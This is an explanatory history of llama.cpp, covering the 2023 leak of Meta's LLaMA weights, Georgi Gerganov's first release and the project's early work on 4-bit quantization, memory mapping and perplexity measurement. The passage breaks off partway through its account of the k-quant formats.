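# The birth of llama.cpp after the LLaMA weights leak, March to mid-2023

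## Meta's LLaMA models and the leak of their weights, February to March 2023

llama.cpp is a free program that runs large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on ordinary computers. The Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released the first version on 10 March 2023, and in June of that year he founded a company, ggml.ai, around the work. The program takes its name from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced two weeks before. Meta meant the models for approved researchers. A week after the announcement somebody posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and from then on anyone could have a copy. Few people owned a machine that could run one.

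### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts text. It takes in text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. A few hundred repetitions produce a paragraph or two. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the post that announced the models, describes them in much the same terms.

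The function contains billions of numbers, which researchers call weights or parameters. They start as random values, and training adjusts them using a vast quantity of existing text to improve the function's predictions. The grammar and *Star Trek* trivia a model can reproduce come from its weights. The code that uses them is short and generic by comparison, and Meta published its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

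Running a finished model to get output, which engineers call inference, generally takes orders of magnitude less computing than training, according to the documentation of Jetstream2, a computing service for American researchers. In *LLaMA*, the paper from Meta's team, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 data-center chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, estimated in March 2023 that one A100 rented for around $2 an hour. At that rate, the final training run alone would have cost about two million dollars. Running the trained model took between one and eight A100s.

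A copy of the weights therefore gives its holder nearly everything the developer paid for, along with control over how the model is used. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a request, close an account, or withdraw the model, but it can't do this to someone who has their own copy and suitable code to run it. That person can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) for any purpose, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (2023) pointed out. A license still legally binds the holder, but nothing in the files enforces it.

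### The release of 24 February

LLaMA came in four sizes, named for their approximate number of weights in billions: 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Meta's team designed them to run efficiently after training. Earlier research on how best to use a given amount of training compute had recommended, for example, training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of text. That advice minimizes the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the model for as long as it stays in service. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same quality and then takes less compute to run. Touvron and colleagues found that a 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller models on a trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available sources.

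Meta's most striking claim was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most benchmarks. The paper's tables support this, though the margins were mostly modest. LLaMA-13B led on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which both models had scores. It was well ahead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 against 60.5), but barely ahead on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the plausible continuation of a passage (79.2 against 78.9). It also led by one to three points on a pair of reading-comprehension tests from Chinese schools. Meta ran the LLaMA tests itself and took the GPT-3 scores from OpenAI's paper, so the conditions may not have matched exactly. The 7B model, the easiest of the four to run, beat GPT-3 on only two of the seven reasoning tests.

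Meta's post spoke of "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but people who wanted the weights had to apply. Meta considered applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Its *LLaMA Model Card*, the data sheet for the models, lists a "non-commercial bespoke license". According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, successful applicants received an email with a personal download link, which they pasted into a short script that downloaded the files.

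### The leak

On Friday, 3 March, a 4chan user posted a torrent of the weights. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* (2023) reports that the user went by "llamanon" and posted the torrent in a long-running thread about AI chatbots on the site's technology board.

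The same magazine puts the post a day earlier, at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday. Time zones do not explain the difference, since it was still Thursday afternoon in Europe and earlier that day in America. The later date, Friday 3 March, is better supported. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, published on 8 March 2023, and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (2023) both give 3 March, and CyberScoop also gives Friday.

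On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a "pull request", which the project's owners may accept or reject. As a joke at Meta's expense, somebody then opened one on the company's own LLaMA repository, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". 80 Level, a site for digital artists, reported that the leaker had filed it and that it proposed replacing the application form with the torrent.

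The leaker had also mistakenly left a personal download link from Meta in the torrent. Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the link in the download script while looking through the files that had already arrived. The link worked and, by Presser's account, delivered the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, about twenty times the speed of the torrent. He posted llama-dl, a script that used the link, on GitHub and publicized it.

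Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser noted the closure in *llama-dl* at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, apparently on Sunday, 5 March, judging by the other dates on the page. He copied the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data, because other providers would have billed him thousands of dollars if the download became popular. By 3:58 the script worked again, using his mirror. His Twitter announcement had more than 140,000 views when he spoke to The Verge on 6 March. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, but he had no count.

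Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with those Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could easily identify the person by checking the link in the torrent against its list of links.

### Meta's response

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. In a statement that Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023) printed in full, the company acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process." It defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta kept sending the models to approved researchers, and Fortune (2023) reported that it had no plans to give up its open research practices. Vice called the leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.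 Researchers were already arguing about whether the leak would do harm.

Despite its calm statement, Meta was trying to get the copies removed. It filed takedown requests after users put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* (2023). By 7 March, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had published one of the notices and warned users not to upload the weights.

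On 20 March, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which demanded the removal of Presser's llama-dl repository under American copyright law. The repository held a script and a page of text, and the weights were hosted at Cloudflare. However, the notice covered "facilitating" a download as well as hosting one. It also asserted that most copies of the repository infringed to the same extent, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories the next day.

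Presser filed a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes reporting by Business Insider. The dispute therefore did not test whether copyright covers a model's weights. The takedowns could not have taken the models out of circulation anyway, since the torrent was still running and llama.cpp had been out for ten days when the notice reached GitHub.

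### Why the first results looked bad

Many people who ran LLaMA in the first days were unimpressed. One asked it about the meaning of life and got a rambling self-description that included the line "I'm not really a party girl." Complaints must have been common, because Meta added the heading "Generations are bad!" to its list of frequently asked questions, which survives in a copy of the code made by the programmer cedrickchee.

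Part of the trouble was that people expected LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT. LLaMA was a raw model that continued whatever text it was given, without the fine-tuning that had turned a version of GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Presser advised users to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence, instead of asking it what the theory of relativity is.

He also found a fault in the part of Meta's code that picks the next token. The model gives each candidate a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. Several settings affect the draw, starting with temperature. If candidate *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring candidates and a high one makes the others more likely. Top-k and top-p remove unlikely candidates.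 Top-k keeps the *k* most probable, while top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to *p*. The size of the top-p group changes at every step. Raschka, in a guide to these settings, notes that two tokens may be enough when the model's prediction is fairly certain, while an uncertain prediction may need hundreds. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

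Meta's default settings were a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling, with no repetition penalty. Presser thought the temperature was far too high and preferred top-k, but he considered the missing penalty the worst problem because the model kept repeating the same point without one. He added the settings one by one, and the output improved so much that he judged it close to Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. On 7 March he posted a note on his download page, which he kept under the name shawwn, saying that nobody had been able to get good results from the model until then because Meta's defaults were poor.

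Presser's evidence was a couple of hours of *Star Trek* prompts, with no measurements, and he may have been wrong about the temperature. If one candidate token is twice as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.4 times as probable at Meta's 0.8 and about 2.7 times at Presser's preferred 0.7, which is a small change. Another early user, whom Presser quoted, got his best results with a fairly high temperature. That user did agree with Presser about the repetition penalty, which probably mattered more than the temperature. Other programmers soon followed Presser. One of them, cedrickchee, whose version has a repetition penalty, names Presser's code as the example to follow for further improvements.

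### Why the weights were not enough

Better settings were no help to people who could not start the program. Each of LLaMA's weights takes part in the calculation of every token, so all of them have to sit in fast memory while the model runs. Meta distributed them as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and the memory a model needs is therefore at least twice its number of weights:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory at 16 bits per weight | GPUs that Meta's code expected |
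|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 1 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26 GB | 2 |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65 GB | 4 |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 8 |

The four add up to about 235 GB, and the complete download, by Presser's count, was 235,164,838,073 bytes.

A typical laptop of the time had 8 or 16 GB of main memory, but Meta's code needed the memory on a graphics card. A computer's central processor, or CPU, handles general work and uses main memory. A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of simple multiplications at once, which suits neural networks, and the cards that AI researchers use have their own, usually smaller, memory. Meta's instructions called for PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. CUDA works only with Nvidia hardware, so the published code could not run on any Apple laptop then on sale.

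The table's figures were too low in practice, because running a model also takes memory for intermediate results. One user whom gHacks quoted on the leak needed about 22 GB of graphics memory to load the 7B model, and Analytics India Magazine put the figure close to 30 GB. Di Ferrante's workstation had four 24 GB cards, an expensive setup for a private person, but their combined 96 GB would not have held the 65B model at 16 bits. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version at all.

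Within days, programmers began reducing the hardware needed to run LLaMA. Some used a library called bitsandbytes to store each weight in 8 bits, which halved the memory required. This fit the smallest model on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and the largest on a single 80 GB A100, which one user rented for $1.50 an hour. The programmer cedrickchee removed the code that split the 13B model across two GPUs and ran it on one. A GitHub user ran the 7B model without a GPU, on a Ryzen 7900X desktop CPU, at several words a second. In a list of such projects, cedrickchee called the CPU version "really under appreciated."

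## The first release of llama.cpp, 10 March 2023

Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in one evening, after coming home from work on the Friday a week after the leak. He could write it that quickly because he had already written most of the parts for other projects over the previous six months. He described this on The Changelog, a software development podcast, in an interview recorded five days after the release.

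### What Gerganov already had

Gerganov has a master's degree in medical physics and went into the software industry after university. He also programs as a hobby. Until the autumn of 2022 he thought people were wasting their effort on neural networks, an opinion he now calls "totally ignorant".

In September 2022 Gerganov was working on ggml, a small C library for the matrix arithmetic used in machine learning. He wanted it to manage memory strictly and to spread work over several processor cores. The oldest files on ggml's GitHub page date from 18 September, and according to the page, the library needs no third-party software. Part of the inspiration was LibNC, a similar library by Fabrice Bellard, the programmer who started FFmpeg and QEMU. As a test, Gerganov followed an online tutorial and used ggml to run GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. He posted the result on Reddit, but almost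 nobody was interested.

A day or two later, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Whisper and GPT-2 are both transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and Gerganov reckoned he already had about 90% of the code he needed. He built whisper.cpp, which became his first hit. One of the podcast's hosts had waited about 20 hours for OpenAI's Python program to transcribe an episode on his Mac, and whisper.cpp transcribed it in four or five minutes. Gerganov warned that such comparisons were uneven, since OpenAI's program by default used a more thorough and much slower method of choosing words.

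By March 2023 he also had a ggml program for GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI with 6 billion weights, and a way to store weights in 4 bits each, which he had worked out for Whisper. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat.

### One evening

When LLaMA came out, Gerganov calculated that the 65B model would need about 40 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, compared with 130 GB in Meta's format. Apple sold laptops with 64 GB. LLaMA's design was also close to GPT-J's, so he copied his GPT-J program and changed the parts that differed. Rickard wrote in *Local LLaMA on a Mac M1* that the port was a little under 1,000 lines, not counting ggml.

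Gerganov saved the "Initial release" at 20:56 Bulgarian time, according to the project's log of changes, *Commit Graph* (2023). GitHub's record for llama.cpp shows that the public page opened two minutes later.

The README (the project's instructions) for llama.cpp (2023) included a warning that the generated text started coherently but usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. The cause was probably a mistake in how the program encoded each token's position in the text. LLaMA encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the position, but the first version rotated only 64 of the 128 numbers in each group. GPT-J also rotates 64, but out of 256, so the figure probably came from the old code. Gerganov fixed the calculation at 23:46. Judging by the clock value in its log, he made a new test run of about 500 tokens just after midnight. He also removed the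 warning.

### How the program produces text

A user first had to convert Meta's files. One script rewrote them in ggml's format at 16 bits per weight, and a second program reduced the weights to 4 bits each. The user could then run the model with one command and a prompt. Gerganov's test prompt was "Building a website can be done in 10 simple steps:".

The program first reads the whole model file into memory, which took 1.3 seconds in the midnight run. It then splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary. The test prompt became 15 tokens, including "Build", "ing", " website" and a marker for the start of the text. "10" became two tokens, one for each digit.

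Each token number selects a list of 4,096 numbers from a table in the model. The lists then pass through 32 layers, one after another. A layer does two things:

1. In the attention step, it multiplies the list by three matrices, compares the result with stored results from earlier tokens, and mixes in information from the tokens that match best. A fourth matrix processes the mixture. This is how the word "it" can pick up a meaning from a noun three sentences back.
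2. In the feed-forward step, three larger matrices transform the list for the current token alone.

The program kept the attention results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It set aside 512 MB for this, enough for 512 tokens.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token using a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings Presser had been adjusting a few days earlier. It prints the token, feeds it back in and goes through all 32 layers again.

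The first version had no repetition penalty, so in the midnight run the model gave ten plausible steps for building a website, then began repeating itself with sentences such as "A website is known as a website when it is hosted." According to the log, contributors were working on a penalty by 12 March.

### Doing the arithmetic on a laptop

Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding, and Gerganov had written ggml to do it quickly on his own computer, a MacBook Pro with Apple's M1 Pro chip. ggml used two features of the chip.

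NEON is a set of CPU instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. An ordinary instruction multiplies one pair of numbers, while a NEON instruction can multiply four pairs of 32-bit numbers or process sixteen 8-bit numbers. Gerganov wrote the NEON code for ggml's heaviest operations by hand. He called this kind of programming tricky and said he was "no expert by far".

Apple's Accelerate library multiplies whole matrices. According to the whisper.cpp README, it runs on a special matrix coprocessor called AMX. The README also says that ggml chose between NEON and Accelerate by the size of the job, and that Accelerate did best on big ones. Gerganov told the podcast that he wasn't sure which hardware Accelerate used and didn't much care, since it was fast. Accelerate suits Whisper, which processes a long stretch of audio at once. A language model writing a reply handles one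 token at a time, and each step multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, so NEON probably handled most of the computation in llama.cpp's first runs.

The first release did not use the graphics processor (GPU), because Gerganov wanted to avoid learning a complicated framework such as CUDA. The Mac later turned out to be a lucky choice, because the CPU and GPU in an Apple chip share one pool of memory. Apple's *Introducing M1 Pro and M1 Max* (2021) lists up to 64 GB of this shared memory, compared with at most 16 GB of graphics memory in PC laptops. Once llama.cpp supported Apple's GPUs, they could run models far too big for a typical graphics card.

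### The 4-bit format

With 4 bits a computer can write only 16 different values, and a model's weights are fractions of many different sizes. Gerganov's format, Q4_0, deals with this by cutting the weights into blocks of 32 and giving each block its own scale. For a block with weights *w*, the scale is

*d* = max|*w*| / 7

and the program stores each weight as the whole number

*q* = round(*w*/*d*),

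which always lies between −7 and 7. To use the weight, it multiplies back: *w* ≈ *q* × *d*.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70. Then *d* is 0.1, and four of the block's weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | *w*/*d* | Stored code | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.30 | −3.0 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

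The error is never more than half of *d*, which is 0.05 here. That is small next to 0.70, but it is enough to turn the smallest weight into 0. A single unusually large weight increases the error in the rest of its block. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, *d* would be 1, the 0.70 would become 1 and the other three would become 0. Because each block holds only 32 weights, this affects at most 31 others.

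The early source code matches this description. It survives in llama.cpp's *Support all LLaMA models + change Q4_0 quantization storage*, a change Gerganov made the next morning. The code finds the largest absolute value in the block, divides it by 7 and stores the result as a 32-bit number. It adds 8 to each quantized value to make it positive and packs two values into each byte. Four bits could also have held −8, but llama.cpp didn't use that value until a later change, *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization*.

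The program rounded the numbers passing through the model to 4 bits, as well as the weights, because its 4-bit multiplication routine took both inputs in Q4_0 format. It did this just before each multiplication. The NEON code could then multiply small whole numbers and apply the two scales once per block, but the extra rounding added a second source of error.

A block takes 16 bytes for its 32 codes and 4 bytes for its scale. That is 160 bits for 32 weights, so the "4-bit" format uses 5 bits per weight.

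The size that the program printed for the 7B model confirms the figure. The dimensions in the log imply 6,738,149,376 weights in the model's matrices, which take 4,211,343,360 bytes at 5 bits each. The program kept some short lists of weights at 32 bits, and these add about a million bytes. Counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes, as the program does, the total is 4,017.27 MB, exactly the size in the log.

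The same arithmetic gives about 8.1 GB for the 13B model, 20.3 GB for 33B and 40.8 GB for 65B, so Gerganov's estimate of 40 GB was right. Including the 512 MB for earlier tokens, the 7B model needed about 4.7 GB, roughly a third of what its weights alone had taken at 16 bits.

### Speed and memory bandwidth

In the midnight run, the 7B model averaged 61.41 milliseconds per token, or about 16 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An earlier run that evening averaged 54.53 milliseconds, but it stopped after about 60 tokens. Later tokens take longer because the attention step has to process more preceding text.

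How fast a model can write depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its main memory. The small, fast caches inside a processor hold only some megabytes, so the program has to fetch all 4.2 billion bytes of weights from main memory again for every token. However quick the arithmetic is, it can't finish before the weights arrive:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

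Reading 4.2 GB every 61.41 milliseconds is about 69 GB a second. Apple rated the M1 Pro at up to 200 GB a second. AnandTech's *Apple Announces M1 Pro & M1 Max* gives a similar figure, 204.8 GB a second, based on the width and probable speed of the chip's memory connection. At 200 GB a second, this model could generate at most about 47 tokens a second, and the first llama.cpp reached roughly a third of that.

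Something other than memory speed was therefore limiting llama.cpp, most likely the work of unpacking and multiplying the 4-bit codes. Gerganov's GPT-J figures support this. On the same type of laptop, his older program took 125 milliseconds per token to run GPT-J with 12 GB of 16-bit weights, so it read 96 GB a second from memory, faster than llama.cpp did. Going from GPT-J to the quantized LLaMA cut the data by almost two thirds but the time by only half. The code could still be improved, and by the time of the interview other programmers were already helping Gerganov with the NEON parts.

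Quantization still increased speed as well as saving memory. At 16 bits per weight, the same bandwidth would allow at most 15 tokens a second for LLaMA-7B, and the rough 4-bit version was already faster. High memory bandwidth also helps explain why MacBooks became popular for this work. According to Apple's comparison, the original M1 had a bandwidth of just under 70 GB a second, all of which llama.cpp's first version would have needed to run at the speed Gerganov measured.

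### What did not work yet

Gerganov wrote in the README, "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." He had tested only the 7B model. Meta had split the larger models into several files, one for each GPU, and he hadn't worked out how to join them. He solved this by 11:28 the next morning. The same change put each block's scale next to its codes, whereas the first version had stored all the scales of a matrix row together, ahead of the codes. The new order apparently made it easier to reassemble rows from several files.

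The 4-bit models ran only on Apple silicon. According to the revised llama.cpp README, people with Linux and Windows PCs should use the 16-bit version for the time being, although it would be much slower. The 16-bit 7B model also needed more than 13 GB of memory, so the release did little at first for owners of ordinary PCs.

Gerganov also doubted his tokenizer, which converts text to token numbers and back. To get the text of each token, his conversion script decoded it with a full stop in front and then removed the full stop. A comment beside this code reads "this is probably wrong". The tokenizer seemed to work for English, but he thought it failed on characters outside the basic Latin set and asked for help.

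The largest unknown was how much the rounding harmed the model's output, which Gerganov had not measured. He could not judge the harm from a fluent paragraph about websites, since a model can lose a fair amount of accuracy and still write good sentences.

The programmer Simon Willison tried llama.cpp within hours of its release. Willison (2023), in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, reported that it worked and that he had been hoping for ages to run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware. He had thought it would be years before a personal computer could run one. His longer notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, show that the 7B model, given "The first man on the moon was", correctly supplied Neil Armstrong's age, middle initial and landing date. Asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it offered "The Stag and Doe Café" and a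 long list of other animals that didn't include otters. Willison couldn't get it to summarize a text, and he attributed this to the lack of fine-tuning.

### Where the weights came from

llama.cpp contained no weights and no way of downloading them. The instructions told users to "obtain the original LLaMA model weights" and put them in a folder, without saying how. Willison's notes filled the gap with two suggestions, Meta's application form and the torrent link in the joke pull request.

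The Changelog's hosts asked Gerganov whether he had had to agree to Meta's strict terms. "I submitted a form, but…" he began, and the hosts laughed. He said he had read the terms, but did not say whether Meta had approved him or which copy of the weights he used. He said he wasn't distributing the model, "so I think that's totally fine." That answered the question of redistribution, but whether a user had permission to run the weights still depended on how that person had got them. By not distributing the weights, llama.cpp also avoided the complaint that Meta made ten days later against llama-dl, which existed only to download them. Gerganov's own code was free for anyone to use and change under the MIT license, which permits commercial use, unlike Meta's license for the weights.

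## From side project to company, March to June 2023

About an hour after Gerganov opened llama.cpp's page, another user posted a link to it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The link went up at 22:01 Bulgarian time, and Gerganov did not fix the position encoding until 23:46, so the first visitors got a program whose output became incoherent after a few dozen tokens. The post still received 989 points and 284 comments, according to a 2026 history of llama.cpp.

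The same history uses archived copies of the GitHub page to track the project's stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. llama.cpp had about 4,500 stars on 14 March and 15,000 on 28 March. The programmer Justine Tunney (2023), who had spent several weeks volunteering on the project, put the number at 19,000 on 5 April. The project therefore gained roughly 1,100 stars a day at first, 750 a day in the second half of March and 500 a day after that. In the first week, Gerganov posted on Twitter that the count was growing faster than that of Stable Diffusion, the image generator that had caused similar excitement the summer before. Users can star a project without running it, however, so these counts don't show how many people used the program.

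The Changelog's hosts asked Gerganov why people were so excited. He had no good answer, but guessed that it was the hype around ChatGPT and the appeal of having an assistant on one's own device. He found Whisper more useful because it solved a well-defined problem.

### Phones, a Raspberry Pi and ordinary PCs

People quickly tried the program on much weaker hardware than Gerganov's laptop. One person got it running on a Google Pixel phone at one token per second. On 12 March, another ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory. Each token took about 10 seconds, so a hundred-token paragraph would take about 17 minutes. The 4-bit weights took up 4.2 GB, too much to fit in memory, so the Pi must have kept reading some of them from storage.

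Support for x86, the processor family in most Windows and Linux PCs, helped more people. Contributors rewrote ggml's most computationally demanding routines using AVX2, the x86 counterpart of the NEON instructions in Arm processors such as Apple's, which let 4-bit models run on ordinary PCs. The mid-March llama.cpp README, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, lists AVX2 and Windows support and gives instructions for Android. According to the README, Gerganov had found that Apple's Accelerate library gave no benefit over NEON for this kind of model, and the program had stopped using it.

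In March Gerganov also set out his aims in a post, "Inference at the edge", which was later linked in llama.cpp's README as the project's "Manifesto". He wanted models to run efficiently at the edge, meaning on the user's own device rather than in a data center. In keeping with this aim, the README's guidelines for contributors were to avoid third-party software and extra files, to consider other operating systems, and to write plain loops instead of fancy modern C++. A contributor later gave the same aim as a reason for rejecting a quantization method that needed many hours on a high-end GPU. In *What 2bit quantization approach are you using?*, a Hugging Face discussion, the contributor wrote that users had to be able to quantize their own models in a reasonable time.

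Gerganov was still doing all this in his free time. He told the podcast that he hoped to get the projects to a point where other people were helping, so that he could do other things.

### Loading a model without copying it

The volunteers' best-known contribution that spring addressed the wait of seconds or minutes before the first token. Whenever a user started llama.cpp, the program read the model file into its own memory. The operating system already keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, so llama.cpp was making a second copy. As Tunney explained, the two copies competed for space. With a large model, the system threw out the cached copy, and llama.cpp had to read the whole file from disk again at the next start.

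Memory mapping avoids the second copy by letting the program use the operating system's cached copy of the file directly. The program calls the mmap function, which makes the file appear as a range of memory. The operating system then reads each part from disk when the program first accesses it.

A contributor called apaz-cli started the work. The first attempt kept the old loader and replaced only its file-reading function with one that used mmap. This made loading 18% faster, but it still copied the data. Tunney came to think that they had been measuring the wrong thing and that the real gain would come from not copying at all. That required the weights to be laid out on disk exactly as the program used them in memory.

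Changing the file format was a lot of work, so Tunney first wrote a quick test to find out whether it would be worthwhile. The test placed everything the program kept in memory, including the loaded model, inside one huge mapped file. On the second start, the model was already in place, so loading was instantaneous. She called this code an "abomination" and threw it away once the test had shown that the change was worth making.

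About a week later an anonymous contributor, slaren, added the first working version to the project. He had noticed that the 7B model didn't need rearranging because Meta distributed it in one piece, so the program could map the existing file and point directly to the weights in it.

The larger models were harder because they came in slices that llama.cpp reassembled at every start. For a model in two parts, Tunney logged more than 200,000 moves, many of them of only 1,600 bytes. mmap could not reassemble the slices because it works in units of 4,096 bytes. Tunney moved this step into the conversion script, which joined the slices once and wrote a single file. For the 65B model, one file of 38 GB replaced eight of 4.8 GB.

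Old files for the larger models no longer worked. Many users had deleted Meta's originals to save disk space, so Tunney wrote a script to convert their llama.cpp files. Another contributor, oKatanaaa, worked out how to do the same mapping on Windows, which lacks mmap but has similar functions.

Tunney announced that LLaMA now loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The title of the note attached to the code, llama.cpp's *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, gives a wider range. The speed-up applies when the file is already in the page cache. After a reboot, the computer still has to read every byte from disk, and mapping the file only shifts some of that wait to the first token. The program saves memory by no longer making a duplicate copy of the weights, which still take up as much room as before.

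### Why 30B did not run in 6 GB

On 31 March the change reached Hacker News under the headline "Llama.cpp 30B runs with only 6GB of RAM now". The post got 1,311 points, more than the launch post had. The model was LLaMA's 33B, which most users called 30B, and its 4-bit file was about 20 GB.

According to *mmap() and the confusion with LLaMa's sparsity*, the 6 GB figure came from htop, which shows how much memory each program uses. Mapped pages sit in the operating system's cache, and htop did not count them as llama.cpp's memory. Some readers believed the figure and explained it by supposing that each token needed only a fraction of the model's weights and that the rest could stay on disk.

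Jeremy Howard (2023), who teaches deep learning, explained the mistake in a Twitter thread on 3 April. The model's layers consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications, each of which uses every number in its matrix. Thirty billion weights at 4 bits each take up 15 billion bytes, before counting the scales and the working memory. Howard allowed one exception, the table in which the program looks up the numbers for each token. The program reads only one row at a time, but the table holds less than 1% of the 33B model's weights.

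llama.cpp could still have run on a computer with 6 GB to spare, because the operating system can drop pages and read them again. It would have had to fetch at least 14 GB for every token, which takes nearly five seconds from a laptop drive that reads 3 GB a second. Martin (2023), in *llama.cpp with the 30B param LLM on my laptop*, reported waiting more than 20 minutes for one snippet of code. Disk reads may have caused the delay, though a slow processor could have done so too.

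The actual benefits were smaller but still useful. Tunney estimated that a PC with 32 GB could run the 30B model comfortably, and Howard pointed out that several copies of the program could now share one set of weights.

Developers did later release models of the kind those readers had imagined. In January 2026 the Hacker News user dataminer linked to a test of one in *A 30B Qwen model walks into a Raspberry Pi*. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. Stored at 2.7 bits per weight, it produced 8 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5. The test still used a Pi with 16 GB of memory, enough for all 10 GB of weights, because each new token may use different ones.

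### Measuring the cost of quantization

In mid-March the README still admitted that nobody knew how much quantization harmed the text. Contributors soon began to measure it with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text that people have already written. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. The README accompanying *llama : Metal inference* (Gerganov, 2023) gives results for a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The speeds are for an M1 Pro laptop using eight processor threads.

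| Format | Bits per weight | 7B file (GB) | 7B perplexity | 13B perplexity | 7B, ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.0 | 13.0 | 5.9066 | 5.2543 | 122 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.9070 | 5.2548 | 67 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.9481 | 5.2706 | 56 |
| Q5_0 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 5.9862 | 5.2856 | 52 |
| Q4_1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.0912 | 5.3608 | 45 |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.1565 | 5.3860 | 43 |

Gerganov's original format, Q4_0, raised the 7B model's perplexity by 4.2% and the 13B model's by 2.5%. The new 5-bit formats cut the increase on 7B to about 1% while adding less than about a gigabyte, and the 8-bit format caused almost no increase. The formats whose names end in 1 store a minimum *m* for each block as well as the scale *d*, so a weight is *m* + *d* × *q*, where *q* is its quantized value. This suits blocks whose weights are not centered on zero.

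For someone with limited memory, it was better to quantize a large model than to run a small one at full precision. The 13B model in Q4_0 took 6.8 GB and had a perplexity of 5.39, while the 7B model at 16 bits took nearly twice the space and had a worse perplexity of 5.91.

In May the project changed its Q4 and Q5 formats, then changed Q4 and Q8 again on the 19th, and each time older files stopped working. Users had to quantize again from the 16-bit weights or download new files. One benefit was that each block's scale shrank from 32 bits to 16, which reduced Q4_0 from 5 bits per weight to 4.5. People who shared quantized models began to state which versions of the program could read them, as on the page for *ggml versions of OpenLLaMa 7B*.

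### The k-quants

In early June the project added a family of formats called k-quants. Iwan Kawrakow, a contributor, had described the idea in April. In *QX_4 quantization* (ikawrakow, 2023), he explained that smaller blocks are more accurate, but every block needs its own scale. With eight weights to a block, a 16-bit scale adds 2 bits per weight, so a 4-bit format uses 6 bits per weight.

Kawrakow's solution was to quantize the scales as well. The April version put 16 blocks of eight weights into a "super-block", stored each block's scale in 8 bits, and added one 16-bit number to convert those scales to their real size. The cost per weight was

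4 + 8/8 + 16/128 = 5.125 bits.

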